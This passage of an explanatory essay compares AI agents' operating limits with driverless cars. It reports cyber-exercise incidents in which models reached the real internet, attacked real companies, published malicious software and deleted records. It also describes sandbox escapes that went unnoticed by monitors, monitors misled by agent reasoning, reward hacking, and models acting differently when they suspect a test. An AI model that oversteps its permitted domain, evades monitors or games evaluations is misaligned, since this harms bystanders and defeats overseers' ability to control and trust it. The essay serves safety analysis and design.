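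According to its instructions, each model had no internet access, but a configuration error in the test environment, which an outside company had built, left a connection open. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products.

| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, then entered a company's database | The session timed out |
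| Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | It lost access |
| Internal research model | Broke into a neighbouring system after its target shut down | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's system after accidentally breaking its target | It used up its computing budget |

In the driving scheme's terms, these were undetected domain exits. The stated domain was a sealed practice network, and the models left it when they reached the internet. Anthropic discovered this only later, by searching its records. The models were still within their competence, because the exercises measured their skill at breaking into computers and they were good at it. Defining the domain by competence would therefore not have alerted the testers. They needed an enforced limit, which they mistakenly thought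 they had.

### Describing the domain in advance

The instructions did not list which systems Opus 4.7 was allowed to attack. When the model failed to find the data on its assigned target, it searched for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found a real company with almost the same name. Researchers later replayed the run and questioned the model at various points. It answered that the company was real 89% of the time, and that it had permission to enter the system 75% of the time. An agent cannot measure permission the way a car can measure rainfall, so it has to infer who owns a system and what the owner has agreed to.

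Better instructions would have helped. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

Such instructions are harder to write for broader tasks. Mythos 5 planned to publish malicious software and needed an account to do so. To get one, it looked for an email address, then a phone number, then money to pay for the number. A designer could hardly have listed these steps beforehand. A restrictive default, which forbids anything unlisted, would have ruled them out, but some tasks need a tool with many uses.

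In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access because a real attacker would have it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The stated domain included using the internet but not attacking bystanders. A list of permitted tools could not have separated the two, because both used the same connection.

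### Observing the exit

A car's rain detector gives the same reading regardless of the car's schedule. In the Mythos 5 incident, however, the same model pursued the task and judged whether its surroundings were real, so the task could influence the judgment. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly identified evidence as coming from real systems only three times, for about 1% of its actions.

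In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that their reasoning was biased and their behaviour reckless. It suggested that training may have contributed, because models train largely in simulations and may assume that they are in one whenever they are unsure. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 situations a model meets are simulated. Even evidence that is 100 times likelier on the real internet then raises the chance that the situation is real only to

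100 / (100 + 999) ≈ 9%

This can't be the whole explanation, since the separate copies had the same training and usually got the answer right. Even a 9% chance of attacking a stranger is a good reason to stop. A car designed to be cautious treats missing information as leaving its domain, but Mythos 5 did not treat doubt that way. When it admitted that real harm was possible and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, would probably not have helped, because a real web page can look much like a simulated one.

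A separate monitor can do better if it doesn't rely on the agent's own account. One of Anthropic's monitors, a second AI model that reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the agent's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Monitors that see only actions can also miss escapes. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The model, which had its safeguards switched off, refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16%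 of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. These figures measure how well a model can escape when asked, not how often it would do so unprompted.

Written reasoning may also become less useful to monitors. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems in AISI's tests that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many properties that let people monitor agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

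### Effects beyond the place of action

Unlike a car, which does its damage where it is, an agent can affect machines it has never contacted. Fifteen outside machines installed software that Mythos 5 had published, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a company's database. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that deliberately install new software to inspect it. Ordinary users could have installed it too, though the public repository removed it within an hour.

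Drone operators can size a ground buffer by calculating how far a falling drone will travel, but there is no similar way to calculate how many strangers will install software that an agent has released. Stopping the agent doesn't recall the software, so the agent's safe state has to account for anything it has already released.

Leaving the domain also changed the consequences of routine actions. If a model deletes an account on a practice network, testers can rebuild it, but a real company may not be able to recover a deleted account. Frameworks that rate an agent's actions by reversibility therefore depend on the agent acting where the designers expect.

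### When the boundary is in the way

An agent trained to finish tasks may look for a way around its limits when it finds no solution within them, whereas a car that meets a barrier doesn't search for a gap. In three of the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the model misbehaved after its assigned target had shut down, broken or yielded nothing.

Anthropic then built simulated tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, the newer Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic suspects the differences come mainly from reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to score well in ways its designers did not intend.

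Written limits also became less effective as an agent worked, whereas a shuttle's barriers do not weaken during a trip. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions.

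Some of the agents also lacked a working fallback. After the early version of Opus 4.6 broke its target, it tried to end the exercise, but another configuration error made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run and offered it a way to quit without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A working exit might have prevented some of the harm even with the internet connection open.

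### Test awareness and approval

An authority that approves a domain assumes that the system will behave in service as it did in tests. This is normally true of cars, although Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests. An AI model can suspect that it is being tested even if nobody programmed it to. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

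Suppose that a model oversteps its limits at a rate a when it suspects a test and at a rate u when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a share w of the runs, the tests measure an overall rate of

wa + (1 − w)u

With w at 0.96 and a measured rate of 1%, u could be as high as 25%, because the model is unsuspecting in only 4% of the runs. The test results would look reassuring but would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in service.

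A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't always affect what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), reports that Anthropic's analysis linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how those choices changed. A model that suspects an alignment test may behave better than usual, but in Anthropic's simulations of the incidents, models took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. An authority therefore can't correct a test result for this bias, because both its size and its direction are unknown.

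In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's investigation of its own incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer. They recommend counting harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of a problem, even if the model's reasoning calls the situation simulated. In their replications, Mythos 5 frequently attacked people even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. A developer who follows their recommendation won't dismiss a bad result, but has no more reason than before to trust a good one.

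An autonomy certificate issued at release may also come too late. It would not have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, which happened during evaluations of the kind the company runs before releasing a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers need access throughout development, because some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally. California already requires a permit to test a prototype driverless car on public roads.

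### Limits that don't depend on the agent

Enforcement can keep a connection blocked whatever the agent concludes about its surroundings. That enforcement was missing in these incidents, so they are weak evidence against enforced domains. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

Anthropic has since introduced monitors that halt a test when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and found that they reliably caught this behaviour in the incident records. Safeguards built for other purposes were less consistent. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because its instructions permit the normal steps of a capture-the-flag exercise. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*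 (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest tests after its own incident and resumed most of its work once it had tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring.

Narrow permissions reduce harm even when they are imperfect. An agent whose login can change one code branch may ruin that branch, but it can't use that login to delete a customer's account. If a company has ten systems of equal value and gives each of ten agents a login to a different one, one misused login exposes a tenth of what a login to all ten would.

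Newer models also exceed their limits less often. In simulated exercises that could not be solved within the permitted limits, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Some of the improvement may come from training on tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, where the model is rewarded only for accepting failure and so, in effect, practises its fallback. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because employees found the model more usable without them, and now considers that a mistake.

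In November 2026, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). This is a large improvement over Mythos 5, but at a rate of 3.1%, an agent would have about an even chance of crossing the boundary at least once in 22 such scenarios, if they were independent. Most everyday tasks are much less likely to prompt this behavior, but a company that runs thousands of agents would still need an enforced limit for the exceptions.

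Enforced limits need their own tests. Before starting an agent, a tester can try to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox. The tester should repeat the test from every machine the agent might take over, because the internal research model reached the internet through its practice targets.

Some tasks also make a stated domain hard to enforce. A customer who wants an agent to book travel can't cut it off from the web, though a payment card with a low limit would cap what it spends. A filter could stop the agent from emailing strangers, but it couldn't reliably tell whether a message to a permitted hotel was honest. The customer has to rely on the agent for that, and the evidence about how it behaves comes largely from tests that it may recognise as tests.
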